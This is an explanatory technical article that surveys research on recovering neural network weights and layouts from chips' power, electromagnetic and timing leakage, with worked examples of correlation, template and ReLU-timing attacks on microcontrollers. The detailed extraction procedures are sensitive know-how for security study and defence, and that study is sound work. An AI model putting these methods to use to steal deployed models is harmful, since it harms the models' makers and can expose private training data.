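# Recovering a neural network's multiplications and full layout from hardware side channels

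## Neural network arithmetic and the signals hardware gives off

A neural network is a set of trained numbers and a fixed procedure for multiplying and adding them. The chip that carries out the procedure takes time, draws power and gives off a weak electromagnetic field, and all three vary slightly with the numbers it processes. Each is a side channel, a physical or timing signal that a computation gives off unintentionally and that depends on secret data. Cryptographers have used side channels since the late 1990s to extract keys from smart cards and similar devices. Since about 2018, researchers have also studied what someone can learn about a hidden neural network by measuring the chip that runs it.

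Whether hardware signals reveal a network's weights, or trained multipliers, matters most to companies that build networks into products. Smart cameras, drones and cars run their networks on board, which cuts delay and keeps users' data off the internet. No interface on such a device exposes the weights, but the device ends up with people the maker has no particular reason to trust, as Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues point out in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026). Anyone who recovers the weights gets the benefit of the data collection, computing time and tuning without paying for them. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi add a privacy concern in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2025). Networks sometimes retain pieces of their training data, so a stolen model tuned on medical records may reveal parts of those records.

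### From one neuron to a matrix multiplication

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs x by a weight w, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias b, and passes the total through an activation function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The activation function is nonlinear. ReLU, the most common one, returns zero for a negative total and the total itself otherwise, while the sigmoid maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights and the bias, which then stay fixed while the inputs change from run to run. This helps an attacker because the same secret weight multiplies many known values.

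A simple processor works through the sum one product at a time and keeps a running total, the partial sum:

z₀ = 0, zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + wᵢxᵢ

Each partial sum passes through the chip's registers as a specific pattern of bits. Most attacks on weights target these sums or the individual products rather than the weights stored in memory.

In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every output of the previous layer, so the weights of a layer with N inputs and M neurons form an N × M matrix. Software usually processes several input vectors at once by stacking them as the rows of a B × N matrix. Multiplying this by the weight matrix gives the sums for all M neurons and all B input vectors in one operation. The dimensions of the weight matrix are the neuron counts of the two layers. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) uses this correspondence in an attack that infers matrix sizes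 from the way library code cuts large matrices into blocks.

Convolutional layers, the staple of image recognition, look different at first. A small grid of weights, the kernel, slides across the image, and at each position the layer multiplies the kernel by the patch of image beneath it and adds up the products. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) uses a 3 × 3 image and a 2 × 2 kernel as its example. Label the pixels a to i, row by row. The kernel fits in four positions, over the patches a b d e, b c e f, d e g h and e f h i. Stretch each patch into a column and the kernel into a row, and the whole convolution becomes one matrix product:

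```
                  | a  b  d  e |
[k1 k2 k3 k4]  ×  | b  c  e  f |  =  [four outputs]
                  | d  e  g  h |
                  | e  f  h  i |
```

Programmers call this rearrangement im2col, and *MicroQonv* (2026) describes it as the most widely used way of turning convolution into matrix multiplication. It uses more memory (the centre pixel e now appears four times) but lets the layer use fast, general-purpose matrix code. A real layer has many kernels, and each adds a row to the left-hand matrix. On microcontrollers, the CMSIS-NN library likewise reduces both convolutional and fully connected layers to matrix multiplication, according to *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026). Matrix multiplication consists of multiplications and additions, so someone who can interpret the signals from those two operations can interpret most of what a network does.

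### How a chip stores a weight

What leaks is bits, so the storage format matters. Many networks use floating-point numbers, the binary version of scientific notation. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. The significand (many papers call it the mantissa) is 1 plus the fraction; the leading 1 takes up no storage because it is always there. With sign bit s, exponent field E and fraction field M, the value is

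(−1)ˢ × (1 + M/2²³) × 2^(E−127)

Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026), in *Guess My Weight*, set the weight they attacked to 1.43. The chip holds it like this:

| Field | Bits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 | positive |
| Exponent | 01111111 | 127, so the multiplier is 2⁰ = 1 |
| Fraction | 01101110000101000111101 | 3,607,101 / 2²³ ≈ 0.42999995 |

No 32-bit floating-point number equals 1.43 exactly, so the stored number is about 1.42999995. The next number that can be stored is about 0.00000012 larger. These gaps widen as numbers grow. Qaiss and colleagues note that in the 16-bit format common on graphics processors, the number after 1.0 is 1.0009765625, while the number after 8.0 is 8.0078125. A small product added to a large partial sum can therefore be lost to rounding, in which case two slightly different weights give the same result.

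Fixed-point storage is simpler because the chip holds an ordinary integer and the program applies a common scale. With a scale of 1/64, the integer 92 stands for 1.4375, the nearest available value to 1.43. Some networks use only a single bit per weight. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) reports attacks on floating-point, fixed-point and single-bit networks running on microcontrollers.

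### Why time, power and radiation depend on data

A program's running time depends on secret data whenever that data affects its branches, operands or memory accesses. The program may run different code for negative and positive numbers, some instructions take longer on some operands, and a value already in the cache arrives sooner than one in main memory.

Power takes a little physics. Most digital chips consist of CMOS gates, small circuits of paired transistors whose output wire sits at a high voltage for a 1 and a low voltage for a 0. The wire and everything attached to it behave like a tiny capacitor. To go from 0 to 1 the gate must charge the capacitor with current from the power supply. Going from 1 to 0 drains the charge to ground, and the supply delivers only a brief pulse while both transistors conduct. A gate whose output stays the same draws almost nothing extra. Standaert, in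 *Introduction to Side-Channel Attacks*, gives the resulting power as

P = C × V² × p × f

where C is the capacitance, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and p the probability that the output goes from 0 to 1 in a clock cycle. The data enter through p.

*Power Side Channels in Security ICs* (Zhang, Vega and Taylor, 2016) analyzes a single AND gate, which is in effect a one-bit multiplier. One input is a fixed secret bit, and the other is a known bit that keeps changing. The output stays constant if the secret bit is 0 and follows the known bit if it is 1. The gate draws current when its output switches, so its average power reveals the secret bit. A floating-point multiplication involves far more gates, but the weight corresponds to the secret bit and the network's input to the known one.

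Electromagnetic signals have the same origin. Current in a wire creates a magnetic field whose strength varies with the current, so if the current depends on the data, the field does too. A probe just above the chip can pick up one region more strongly than others, whereas a measurement at the supply pin combines the current drawn by everything connected to it. Researchers nearly always measure at close range, but in *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) detected a graphics processor's emissions from 100 cm away, through glass.

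### Leakage models

A recording of power or radiation is a series of voltages. To connect it to data, an attacker needs a leakage model, a rule that predicts the signal from the value in the chip. Most of the literature uses two such models, based on Hamming weight and Hamming distance. The Hamming weight of a value is the number of 1 bits in it. The Hamming distance between two values is the number of bits that change when one replaces the other. In the example from *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), the Hamming weight of 10110010 is 4, and its Hamming distance from 11011001 is 5.

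Hamming distance is closer to the physics than Hamming weight, since current flows when bits switch. The two are equal when all the wires of a data bus return to 0 before each transfer, because the number of wires that switch is then the number of 1s in the new value. *Power Analysis Based Side Channel Attack* (2018) gives this as the reason Hamming weight works for most microcontrollers. Researchers more often use Hamming distance for FPGAs (chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure) and graphics processors. For a neuron, the Hamming weight model predicts a signal proportional to the number of 1s in the partial sum, and the Hamming distance model predicts a signal proportional to the number of bits that flip when one partial sum overwrites the last.

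Morse, Kerrison and Eder (2016), in *On the limitations of analysing worst-case dynamic energy of processing*, tested such crude counts on a real embedded processor, the Xcore XS1-L. They measured its power while it added every pair of numbers from 0 to 255, alternating each addition with an addition of zeros so that every 1 bit had to switch. Each 1 in the result added about 4.4 milliwatts, and each 1 in the inputs about 1.3. The additions accounted for between 17% and 37% of the core's power, depending only on the operands. Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011), in *Introduction to differential power analysis*, had earlier illustrated data dependence by comparing the sum of the hexadecimal bytes A7 and B9 with that of 01 and 00. Based on the Xcore figures, the first sum should use about 26 milliwatts and the second about 6.

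Up to 12 milliwatts of variation remained after Morse and colleagues subtracted both effects. Both models also assume, as Standaert points out, that every bit contributes equally and that switching a bit from 0 to 1 uses as much power as switching it from 1 to 0, but neither assumption is quite true.

A more basic limit is that counting the 1s in a value discards most of its information. A 32-bit value has over four billion possible patterns but only 33 possible counts, known as Hamming weights. The stored form of 1.43 contains nineteen 1s, and so does the next floating-point number, so an attacker who measured the count perfectly still could not tell them apart. To recover a network weight, the attacker has to multiply it by many different inputs and compare the resulting counts.

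### One trace or thousands

A trace is one recording of the signal while the device processes one input. Simple power analysis identifies operations directly from the shape of one or a few traces. In Standaert's example, a smart card running the AES cipher produces a pattern that visibly repeats ten times, once per round. Loops and changes of operation show up in the same way, so the technique is well suited to recovering the structure of a computation.

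The value of a weight has a much fainter effect, and for that the usual tool is correlation power analysis, or CPA. The attacker records traces for many known inputs and draws up a list of candidate weights. For each candidate, the attacker computes the product or partial sum that every input would have produced and uses the leakage model to predict the signal. Call the prediction for trace n hₙ and the measurement pₙ, with averages h̄ and p̄. The score of the candidate is the ordinary correlation coefficient:

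ρ = Σ(hₙ − h̄)(pₙ − p̄) / √[Σ(hₙ − h̄)² × Σ(pₙ − p̄)²]

With enough traces, the correct candidate should score highest at the moment the chip handles that value. The method works on one small secret at a time, so the attacker doesn't have to guess the whole network at once.

Kocher and colleagues' smart-card data show why the number of traces matters. They recorded 4,000 encryptions and sorted the traces by a single bit of an intermediate value. Average power was 116.9 units when the bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0, with a spread of about 10 units within each group. An attacker can learn little about the bit from one trace. But with some 2,000 traces in each group, the random error in the difference between the averages shrinks to about a third of a unit, so the five-unit gap is easy to detect.

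### Who the attacker is

Most of this research assumes a passive attacker, who has the device in hand and measures the chip's normal operation without inducing faults. Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, also count choosing the network's inputs as passive, since the device is built to respond to inputs. The attacker must at least know the inputs, because CPA requires them to predict the products. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019), in *CSI NN*, expect a maker who cares about secrecy to block memory readback and the debugging port, so the attacker cannot read the weights directly from memory.

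Individual studies make further assumptions, which affect how widely their results apply. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) report in their survey *SoK* that every published method for extracting weights either assumed that the attacker already knew the architecture or extracted it first. Some studies also assume that the attacker has an identical device to practise on, with weights of the attacker's choosing. Fillo and colleagues make that assumption, but their experiment used the same board as both practice device and target, reprogrammed in between, so the attack did not have to deal with differences between chips.

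An attacker who rents space on the same cloud machine as the network can run a program that watches the processor's shared cache. This requires no probe, but the attacker learns more about the sizes of the matrices than about the values in them, because the cache reveals which memory the network accesses and when. An attacker who can only query the model has even less information and must work mathematically from its inputs and outputs. The owner can limit the number of queries or blur the answers, but neither measure stops an attacker with a probe. Some devices let software read built-in power sensors remotely, so measuring power does not always require a probe, but Qaiss and colleagues doubt that such readings are fine enough to recover weights.

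### Three goals

A "stolen" network can refer to very different things in different reports. The most modest goal is to recover the architecture, which consists of the number, type and order of the layers, the number of neurons in each, and the activation functions. The architecture doesn't include the weights, but knowing it saves a competitor much of the expensive trial and error of design, and most attacks on the weights start from it.

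Functional recovery means obtaining a network that performs like the original even though its weights differ slightly. For example, a weight of 1.4300 in place of 1.42999995 will rarely change an answer. Cryptography has no real equivalent, because a key with one wrong bit is useless. An attacker may not need every weight either. Many companies adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights, and Horvath and colleagues observe in *Kraken* that an attacker who has the public model needs only those additional weights.

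Bit-exact recovery means getting every stored bit of a weight right, including the last bits of the fraction, which have the least effect on the result. Fillo and colleagues achieved it for one first-layer weight of a small network, with a 99% success rate from 171 traces.

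## Recovering a weight from the power used by its multiplication

The simplest way to recover a weight is to measure the chip while it multiplies that weight by a known input. The product m = x·w depends on only two numbers, and the attacker already has one of them. Correlation power analysis can then test every value the weight might have. For each candidate c, the Hamming weight model (HW for short) predicts a signal for every input xₙ:

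hₙ(c) = HW(xₙ × c)

The attacker then uses the correlation formula given earlier to calculate ρ(c), the match between these predictions and the measured signals. The best guess is the candidate with the largest absolute value of ρ(c). *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) uses the same rule. The sign doesn't matter because a reading can rise or fall with the number of 1s, depending on the measuring circuit. For example, all the useful correlations were negative on the board that Fillo and colleagues used. An attacker who doesn't know exactly when the multiplication happens can calculate ρ(c) at every point of the trace and keep the strongest result.

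### A worked example

Suppose a weight is a whole number from 1 to 7 and its secret value is 3. The attacker feeds in 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the chip computes 3, 9, 15 and 21. In binary, these products are 11, 1001, 1111 and 10101, with Hamming weights of 2, 2, 4 and 3. If the chip draws 10 units of power plus 2 for every 1 in the binary result, and there is no noise, the attacker measures 14, 14, 18 and 16. The attacker doesn't need to know the 10 or the 2, because adding a constant to the measurements or multiplying them by a positive constant doesn't change a correlation.

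| Candidate | Products | Predicted Hamming weights | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2, 6, 10, 14 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 3, 9, 15, 21 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4, 12, 20, 28 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 5, 15, 25, 35 | 2, 4, 3, 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 6, 18, 30, 42 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 7, 21, 35, 49 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | undefined |

Candidate 5's predictions differ from their average of 3 by −1, 1, 0 and 0, while the true Hamming weights differ from their average of 2.75 by −0.75, −0.75, 1.25 and 0.25. Multiplying these pairs gives 0.75, −0.75, 0 and 0, which add up to zero. Candidate 7's predictions are all the same, so the correlation formula divides by zero. Adding 9 as an input would solve that problem, because 7 × 9 is 63, which has six 1s in binary.

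However, no extra input can separate 6 from 3. Multiplying an input by 6 gives twice the product of multiplying it by 3. Doubling a binary number shifts its bits one place left and adds a 0 at the end, so the number of 1s stays the same unless a 1 is shifted out of the register. An attacker who sees only the Hamming weights of the products can narrow the weight down to 3 or 6 but can't tell which it is.

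Floating-point weights have a milder form of this problem. Doubling a weight adds 1 to the exponent field of every product and leaves the fraction bits unchanged. Going from 125 to 126 changes the exponent bits from 01111101 to 01111110, which both contain six 1s, while going from 126 to 127 raises the count by one. Qaiss and colleagues compared correct weights with the closest candidates that differed only in the exponent. In at least 98% of cases, the Hamming weights of the two products differed by zero or one. Their simulated attack could still tell the candidates apart because the difference varied from input to input and the simulation had no noise. They warn that most of this ability disappears with noisy traces.

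### Floating-point weights, one byte at a time

Batina and colleagues tried the method on an 8-bit ATmega328P microcontroller, whose package they had opened to get a cleaner electromagnetic signal. The network used 32-bit floats, but the chip's registers hold only eight bits, so each product took up four registers. The researchers could therefore attack each byte of the product separately.

They assumed that the weight lay between −5 and 5 and tested values 0.01 apart. They recovered the significand before the sign and exponent, so they needed to test only the positive half of the range, or about 500 candidates. Each experiment used 1,000 traces with random inputs between −1 and 1. For a weight of 2.43, the correlations were fairly low but still good enough to recover the weight to the chosen precision of 0.01. They were spread over several clock cycles because the multiplication routine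 did not always take the same time.

The researchers also tried a variant that does not depend on decimal steps. The seven leading fraction bits of a float share a register, so the researchers tested all 128 settings of those bits and set the remaining fraction bits to 0. This gave the correct leading bits for a weight of 1.635. For a weight of 0.89, the candidate with the highest correlation was a wrong one, 0.890625.

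The attack found the closest of the 128 available values to 0.89, although the recovered fraction begins 1100100 and the fraction of 0.89 begins 1100011. A fraction of 1100011 followed by zeros stands for 0.88671875, which is about five times further from 0.89 than the recovered value. Batina and colleagues count the result as a success, since a weight that is off by 0.0006 is still useful.

The attack also recovered a weight of 2.453 on a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3, a more modern chip with a noisier signal. This took about twice as many traces, which added less than a minute of measuring.

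### Eight-bit weights

Small devices often store weights as 8-bit integers, which leaves only 256 candidates, but the attack can still require many traces. Batina and colleagues also attacked an 8-bit image-recognition network on the Cortex-M3. The chip first stored each product in a wide integer variable and later converted it to eight bits. They needed about 50,000 traces to identify the weight from the wide product, where the correlation was only about 0.1, but about 10,000 were enough with the converted value, where the correlation was about 0.34.

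Part of the reason is probably that chips usually store a small negative number in a wide variable with a long row of 1s at the start. The Hamming weight of the wide product then depends mostly on the product's sign, which every candidate weight with the correct sign predicts correctly. The random error in a correlation over 50,000 traces is only about 0.004, so a correlation of 0.1 is easy to detect. Most of the traces are presumably needed to separate the correct weight from other candidates with similar predictions.

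The share of weights recovered also depends on the leakage model. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (Jap, Breier and colleagues, 2024) simulated attacks on 8-bit weights with 100,000 traces each. Each bit made its own contribution to the simulated chip's signal, whereas the Hamming weight model treats all bits equally. When the contributions were fairly equal (a standard deviation of 0.3 around an average of 1), an attacker using the Hamming weight model recovered 80.7% of the weights. With a standard deviation of 1, the attacker recovered 33.5%, and knowing the exact contribution of each bit raised this only to 46.7%.

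When several candidates shared the highest correlation, Jap and colleagues chose the one whose predicted signals had the total closest to the measured total. This can separate candidates whose predictions differ by a constant, but not 3 from 6 in the worked example, because their predictions are identical.

### From one weight to the next

A neuron adds its products together, and the running total offers a way to recover all its weights in order. The attacker starts with the first weight, whose product is the whole of the first partial sum. Once that weight is known, the attacker can calculate the partial sum zₙ for every input and test candidates for the second weight with

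hₙ(c) = HW(zₙ + xₙ × c)

where xₙ is now the input that the second weight multiplies. The same step gives the third weight, and so on to the end of the neuron. After a whole layer, the attacker can compute the layer's outputs, which are the known inputs for the next layer. The weakness is that each step relies on the earlier ones, so a badly wrong weight spoils the predictions for those that follow.

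The addition also helps resolve the ambiguity in the first weight. Suppose the neuron in the worked example has a second weight of 5, and its second input is 5, 3, 1 and 2 in the four runs. The partial sums are 28, 24, 20 and 31, with Hamming weights of 3, 2, 2 and 5. An attacker who correctly guessed that the first weight is 3 finds a perfect correlation for a second weight of 5. An attacker who guessed 6 gets a correlation of at most 0.94 with any second weight from 1 to 7. The pair 6 and 10 would tie with 3 and 5 because it doubles every partial sum, but 10 is outside the allowed range.

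Li, Tiwari and Orshansky (2021), in *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators*, used this idea on an FPGA that multiplied three inputs by three 8-bit weights and added the results. Even with 100,000 traces, they could not identify the first weight from its product alone. The correct value ranked about 50th of 256 candidates, because many candidates led to similar predictions. For the second weight, the candidates' predictions after the addition hardly resembled each other.

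So they kept the 50 best guesses for the first weight, found the best second and third weights to go with each guess, and chose the combination with the highest final correlation. This recovered all three weights (120, 73 and −96) from as few as 20,000 traces. Doubling or halving all three weights could not have produced a tie, because 240 is too large for a signed 8-bit number and half of 73 is not a whole number.

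More recent measurements on an ordinary microcontroller show the same pattern. Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026), in *Double Strike*, attacked an 8-bit network on an ARM Cortex-M4 as a baseline for their study of a defence. They targeted the second to eighth weights of each of five neurons, omitting the first because of its ambiguity, and recovered 34 of the 35 within 50,000 traces. They gave the attacker the correct values of all earlier weights at each step, so this shows that the individual steps work but not that an attacker could complete the chain without help.

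Casalino and colleagues also noticed that some weights leaked during the next multiplication instead of their own. They suspect that the processor's internal design causes this. An attacker who looked only at each weight's own multiplication would have missed those weights.

### Higher precision on a faster chip

A precision of 0.01 is too coarse for an attacker who wants a faithful copy of a network, but testing all four billion 32-bit patterns for every weight would take a very long time. Joud, Moëllic and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt at a more precise attack in *A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters*. They targeted an ARM Cortex-M7, a faster microcontroller with a hardware unit that completes a floating-point calculation in a single clock cycle. They measured the chip's electromagnetic field without opening its package.

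The attack first searched for the weight's size, leaving its sign for later. The first round tested every combination of the eight exponent bits and the eight leading fraction bits, excluding values above 5, and kept the five candidates with the highest correlations. The second round used all 32 bits to test evenly spaced values in an interval 0.05 wide around each of the five, and again kept the best five. Two more rounds narrowed the intervals to 0.001 and then 0.00002. Each round compares a modest number of candidates, and the search can continue as long as the correlation improves.

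In simulations with little noise, this procedure recovered 94% of weights to within a millionth of the true value. On the real chip, the researchers recorded 150,000 traces for each experiment and averaged them in groups of 50. They estimated a weight of 0.793281 in two different programs, with errors of 0.0000000409 and 0.0000000187. The smaller error equals the distance between 0.793281 and the nearest 32-bit number, so they had recovered the stored weight exactly in that program and the adjacent 32-bit number in the other.

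Results for a complete neuron with four inputs were nearly as good, with errors from about 0.00000004 to 0.00000036. The size of an error can be a misleading guide to how many bits are correct, because small floating-point numbers lie much closer together than large ones. The smallest weight, 0.00123456, had one of the smallest errors, but its estimate was about 360 floating-point values away from the correct one.

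Joud and colleagues then recovered all 64 weights of a small network with five hidden layers, with a worst error of about 0.000007. But they had created the network for the test, with only positive weights and no biases. Recovering the signs of weights takes extra work whenever a layer's inputs can't be negative.

Biases were harder to recover than weights. In simulations where the neuron added its bias last, the researchers came within 0.001 of the true value for 97% of weights but only 36% of biases, counting only values whose sign they had got right. The probable reason is that adding a small bias to a large sum can leave the rounded result unchanged, so the bias doesn't show up in the signal. The researchers left this problem for future work.

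Their setting also favoured the attacker. They wrote the network's code themselves and turned off compiler optimization, so the chip stored every result in memory, where it leaked. They assumed the attacker knew the architecture and could use an identical device to find the relevant parts of each trace.

### Learning a chip's signal in advance

An attacker with an identical device can also measure its leakage instead of assuming a leakage model. In a template attack, the attacker first runs this device with known weights and records the signal for different values of the product. The templates built from these recordings contain the average signal and the typical noise. The attacker then measures the target and looks for the weight that makes the measured traces most likely under the templates.

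Fillo and colleagues used this approach in October 2026 to recover every bit of a weight. Their target was the weight of 1.43 described earlier, the first weight in the first layer of a small network on an ARM Cortex-M4. To build the templates, they recorded 50,000 traces with random inputs between −1 and 1. They gave all the network's weights new random values every 100 traces, which gave 500 different networks, so that the templates would describe the multiplication and not the rest of one particular network.

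The researchers kept five readings from each trace, at points where the signal correlated strongly with the Hamming weight of the product (between 0.74 and 0.93, ignoring the sign). They grouped the traces by Hamming weight and averaged each of the five readings within each group. Only 16 of the 33 possible Hamming weights occurred often enough for a reliable average. These averages lay almost on a straight line, so the simple Hamming weight model suited this chip well, and the researchers extended the line to estimate the other 17. The noise was two to three times as large as the gap between neighbouring groups, so they could learn little about the product from a single trace.

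To score a candidate c, they added up how well it explained each trace:

L(c) = −½ Σ (tₙ − μₙ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (tₙ − μₙ)

Here tₙ is the set of five readings from trace n, and μₙ is the template average for the Hamming weight that c predicts for that input. The matrix S describes how noisy each of the five readings is and how their noise varies together. Each term is a squared distance between measurement and prediction that counts noisy readings less. The best candidate has the score closest to zero.

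The search went from coarse to exact in three stages:

| Stage | Candidates | Bits of the product used |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 40,001 values from −2 to 2, spaced 0.0001 apart | 17 |
| Fine | 201 values around each of the six best, spaced 0.000001 apart | 23 |
| Exact | 22,550 storable numbers | 32 |

The early stages ignore the last bits of the product because those bits are useful only when the candidate is almost exactly right. A slightly wrong candidate gives a product with correct leading bits but practically random final bits, which would add noise to the comparison. The whole search tests about 64,000 candidates, compared with the roughly two billion 32-bit numbers between −2 and 2.

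Using 1,000 traces from the target, the coarse stage produced six finalists: 1.4299, 0.7150, 0.3575, 0.1787, 0.0894 and −1.4300. The first is close to the true weight, and the others are close to a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of it, and its negative. This is the floating-point version of the tie between 3 and 6. The fine stage settled on 1.4299961, which is 33 storable numbers below the true weight. The exact stage then tested the 1,025 storable numbers nearest that estimate. Fillo and colleagues had anticipated the ties, so it also tested copies of these numbers scaled by powers of two and copies with the opposite sign. It found the correct 32 bits.

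The last fraction bits were easier to recover than the exponent. When the researchers used the traces in the order they had recorded them, the true weight outscored all 1,024 of its nearest neighbours after only seven traces. A tiny change in the weight alters the final bits of the product irregularly from one input to the next, so the predictions for neighbouring weights soon diverge. Candidates that differed from the true weight by a power of two took many more traces to rule out, and 1/256 of the true weight ranked first until the attack had 446 traces.

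That order was unusually difficult. Fillo and colleagues repeated the attack 100 times on random selections from 5,000 traces, counting an attempt as a success only if every bit was correct. The attack succeeded 64% of the time with 38 traces, 88% with 73, 95% with 138 and 99% with 171. From 263 traces up to the maximum of 500, all 100 attempts succeeded. An unlucky attacker could still need more than 263, because the attack failed in the original order between 263 and 446 traces.

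These numbers are much lower than the tens of thousands of traces in the attacks on 8-bit weights, but they exclude the 50,000 traces used to build the templates. An attacker could reuse the templates for other values of this weight without collecting those traces again. It is less clear that the templates would work on another board, since Fillo and colleagues built them using the target board itself.

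The choice of weight also made the attack easier. The running total was still zero, so the sum after the addition depended only on the secret weight and an input the attacker could choose. For a later weight in the same neuron, the attacker would need to know the earlier weights or observe the product separately before the addition. For deeper layers, the attacker would have to calculate the inputs from weights already recovered.

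The software probably also made the weight easier to recover. The Cortex-M4 had a hardware floating-point unit, but the default compiler settings left it unused, so a library routine carried out each multiplication in many small integer steps. The signal correlated with the product at several moments during the routine and the steps after it. A hardware unit like the one in Joud and colleagues' Cortex-M7 completes the multiplication in a single cycle, so the signal may correlate with the product at fewer moments. Fillo and colleagues did not test a hardware unit or try to recover a second weight.

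## Recovering weights from how long arithmetic takes

When a processor multiplies floating-point numbers in software, both the running time and the power consumption can reveal a weight. The software routine uses integer instructions, and some pairs of numbers need more instructions than others. A hardware floating-point unit usually takes a fixed number of clock cycles.

To multiply two floating-point numbers, the routine adds their exponents, multiplies their significands, and, if necessary, adjusts the result so that its significand is at least 1 and less than 2. For example, 1.25 × 1.5 is 1.875, which is already in range. But 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25, so the routine halves it to 1.125 and adds 1 to the exponent. Whether it needs this extra step depends only on the significands. If a weight's significand is 1.25, inputs with significands of 1.6 or more trigger the step. If it is 1.5, the threshold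 is about 1.33. An attacker can narrow the weight down by trying many inputs and seeing where the time changes.

A hardware floating-point multiplier removes this leak if it takes the same number of cycles whether or not the product needs adjusting, as the one in Joud and colleagues' Cortex-M7 does. The program has to use that multiplier, though, and the program that Fillo and colleagues attacked did not use one. A hardware integer multiplier isn't enough, because the rest of the floating-point routine still runs in software.

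### Significands from a table of times

In *Leaky Nets*, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) built a complete attack based on these differences. They developed it on the ATmega328P, the 8-bit microcontroller that Batina and colleagues had also used. They found the start and end of each multiplication, addition and ReLU in the chip's power trace, then used only the durations. They assumed the attacker already knew the number of layers and neurons and could choose the inputs, limited to whole numbers from 0 to 255, the usual format for image pixels.

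On this chip, multiplication time depended on the significands of the two numbers but not on their exponents. The researchers timed 128 evenly spaced weight significands, each with 128 input significands. The input significands ran from 1 to 1.9921875 in steps of 1/128, and are the significands of the whole numbers from 128 to 255. No two weight significands produced the same pattern of times.

To recover an unknown weight, the attacker multiplies it by the same inputs and looks for the pattern in the table that correlates best with the measured times. This gives the seven leading fraction bits, enough to determine the significand to within 1%, but the attacker still needs the weight's sign and exponent. The attacker needs to build the table only once for each type of processor.

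### Signs and exponents from ReLU

The attacker gets the missing information from the activation function, ReLU. On this chip, ReLU took more cycles when the neuron's sum was negative than when it was positive, so its duration reveals the sign of the sum. The attacker sets every input except one to zero, which reduces the sum to wx + b, where w is the weight, x is the remaining input and b is the bias. The attacker then raises x from 0 until the sign flips. At that point wx + b is close to zero, so b is about −wx. Hua, Zhang and Suh had used a similar idea in 2018, according to Maji and colleagues.

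The example neuron has five weights. With all inputs at zero, the ReLU time shows that the bias is negative. When the attacker raises the first input, the sign of the neuron's sum flips at 196, so w₁ is positive and the bias is about −196 × w₁. The timing table gives the significand of w₁, 1.0391, but not its exponent. The attacker sets the exponent to 0 and treats w₁ as 1.0391, which makes the bias about −203.7. Both estimates are four times the true values, 0.2598 and −50.9.

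The other weights can be recovered on the same enlarged scale. Raising the fourth input alone flips the sign at 173, so w₄ should be about 203.7 / 173 = 1.18. Its significand from the table is 1.1797, which fits with an exponent of 0. The crossing only has to be accurate enough to determine the power of two, because the significand is already known from the table.

Raising any of the other three inputs alone never flips the sign, because two of their weights are negative, like the bias, and the third is too small to overcome the bias. To find w₂, the attacker sets the first input to 255, which makes the sum positive, and then raises the second input until the sum turns negative at 74. For w₃ and w₅, the attacker holds the unknown weight's input at 255 and raises the first input instead. The crossing moves from 196 to 213 for w₃, so w₃ must be negative, and to 188 for w₅, so w₅ must be positive.

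| Parameter | True value | Crossing | Recovered value |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.2598 | x₁ = 196 | 1.0391 |
| w₂ | −0.2088 | x₂ = 74, with x₁ = 255 | −0.8320 |
| w₃ | −0.0170 | x₁ = 213, with x₃ = 255 | −0.0679 |
| w₄ | 0.2951 | x₄ = 173 | 1.1797 |
| w₅ | 0.0088 | x₁ = 188, with x₅ = 255 | 0.0352 |
| b | −50.90 | from w₁ | −203.7 |

### Why the wrong scale gives the right answer

Every recovered value in the table is about four times too large. Scaling the input to ReLU by any positive k scales its output by the same amount, since ReLU(kz) = k × ReLU(z). If the attacker's copy of a layer has weights and biases four times too large, its outputs are therefore four times too large. The next layer's biases then have to grow by the same factor, and they do, because the attacker calculates them from the enlarged inputs. Every class score is multiplied by the same factor, so scores of 2, 5 and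 3 become 8, 20 and 12, and the second class still has the highest score.

The factor depends on which weight the attacker uses as the reference in each neuron, so it can differ between neurons in the same layer. In hidden layers these differences don't matter, because the attacker's estimates of the following weights compensate for them. In the last layer they could change which class scores highest, so the attacker needs a common factor for all the output neurons. Maji and colleagues say that the timing of the final comparison between class scores leaks enough to recover unknown factors. Sigmoid and tanh also leak more through their timing than ReLU does, which makes the factors easier to find in networks that use them.

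The sign of a neuron's sum can also leak through power readings, without any timing. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* describes an attack that repeats a ReLU many times and infers the sign from RAPL, the energy meter built into Intel processors. The attacker then solves equations for the weights, layer by layer. Qaiss and colleagues' doubts about built-in power readings matter less here, because the attack needs only one bit from each ReLU.

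### Fixed-point and binary weights

Fixed-point networks use ordinary integer multiplication, so Maji and colleagues relied entirely on ReLU. Their example used 4-bit weights and an 8-bit bias. With whole numbers, the crossing is −b/w rounded up, and the attacker can calculate it for every possible pair of weight and bias to make a table that works for any processor.

In the example neuron, the ReLU time with all inputs at zero showed that the bias was positive, and the first weight produced a crossing at 108. A weight of −1 and a bias of 108 fit this result. A weight of −2 would require a bias of 215 or 216, which is too large for a signed 8-bit number. Once the attacker knows the bias, another weight with a crossing at 16 must be −7, because 108/7 is 15.4, which rounds up to 16. Weights of −6 and −8 would produce crossings at 18 and 14.

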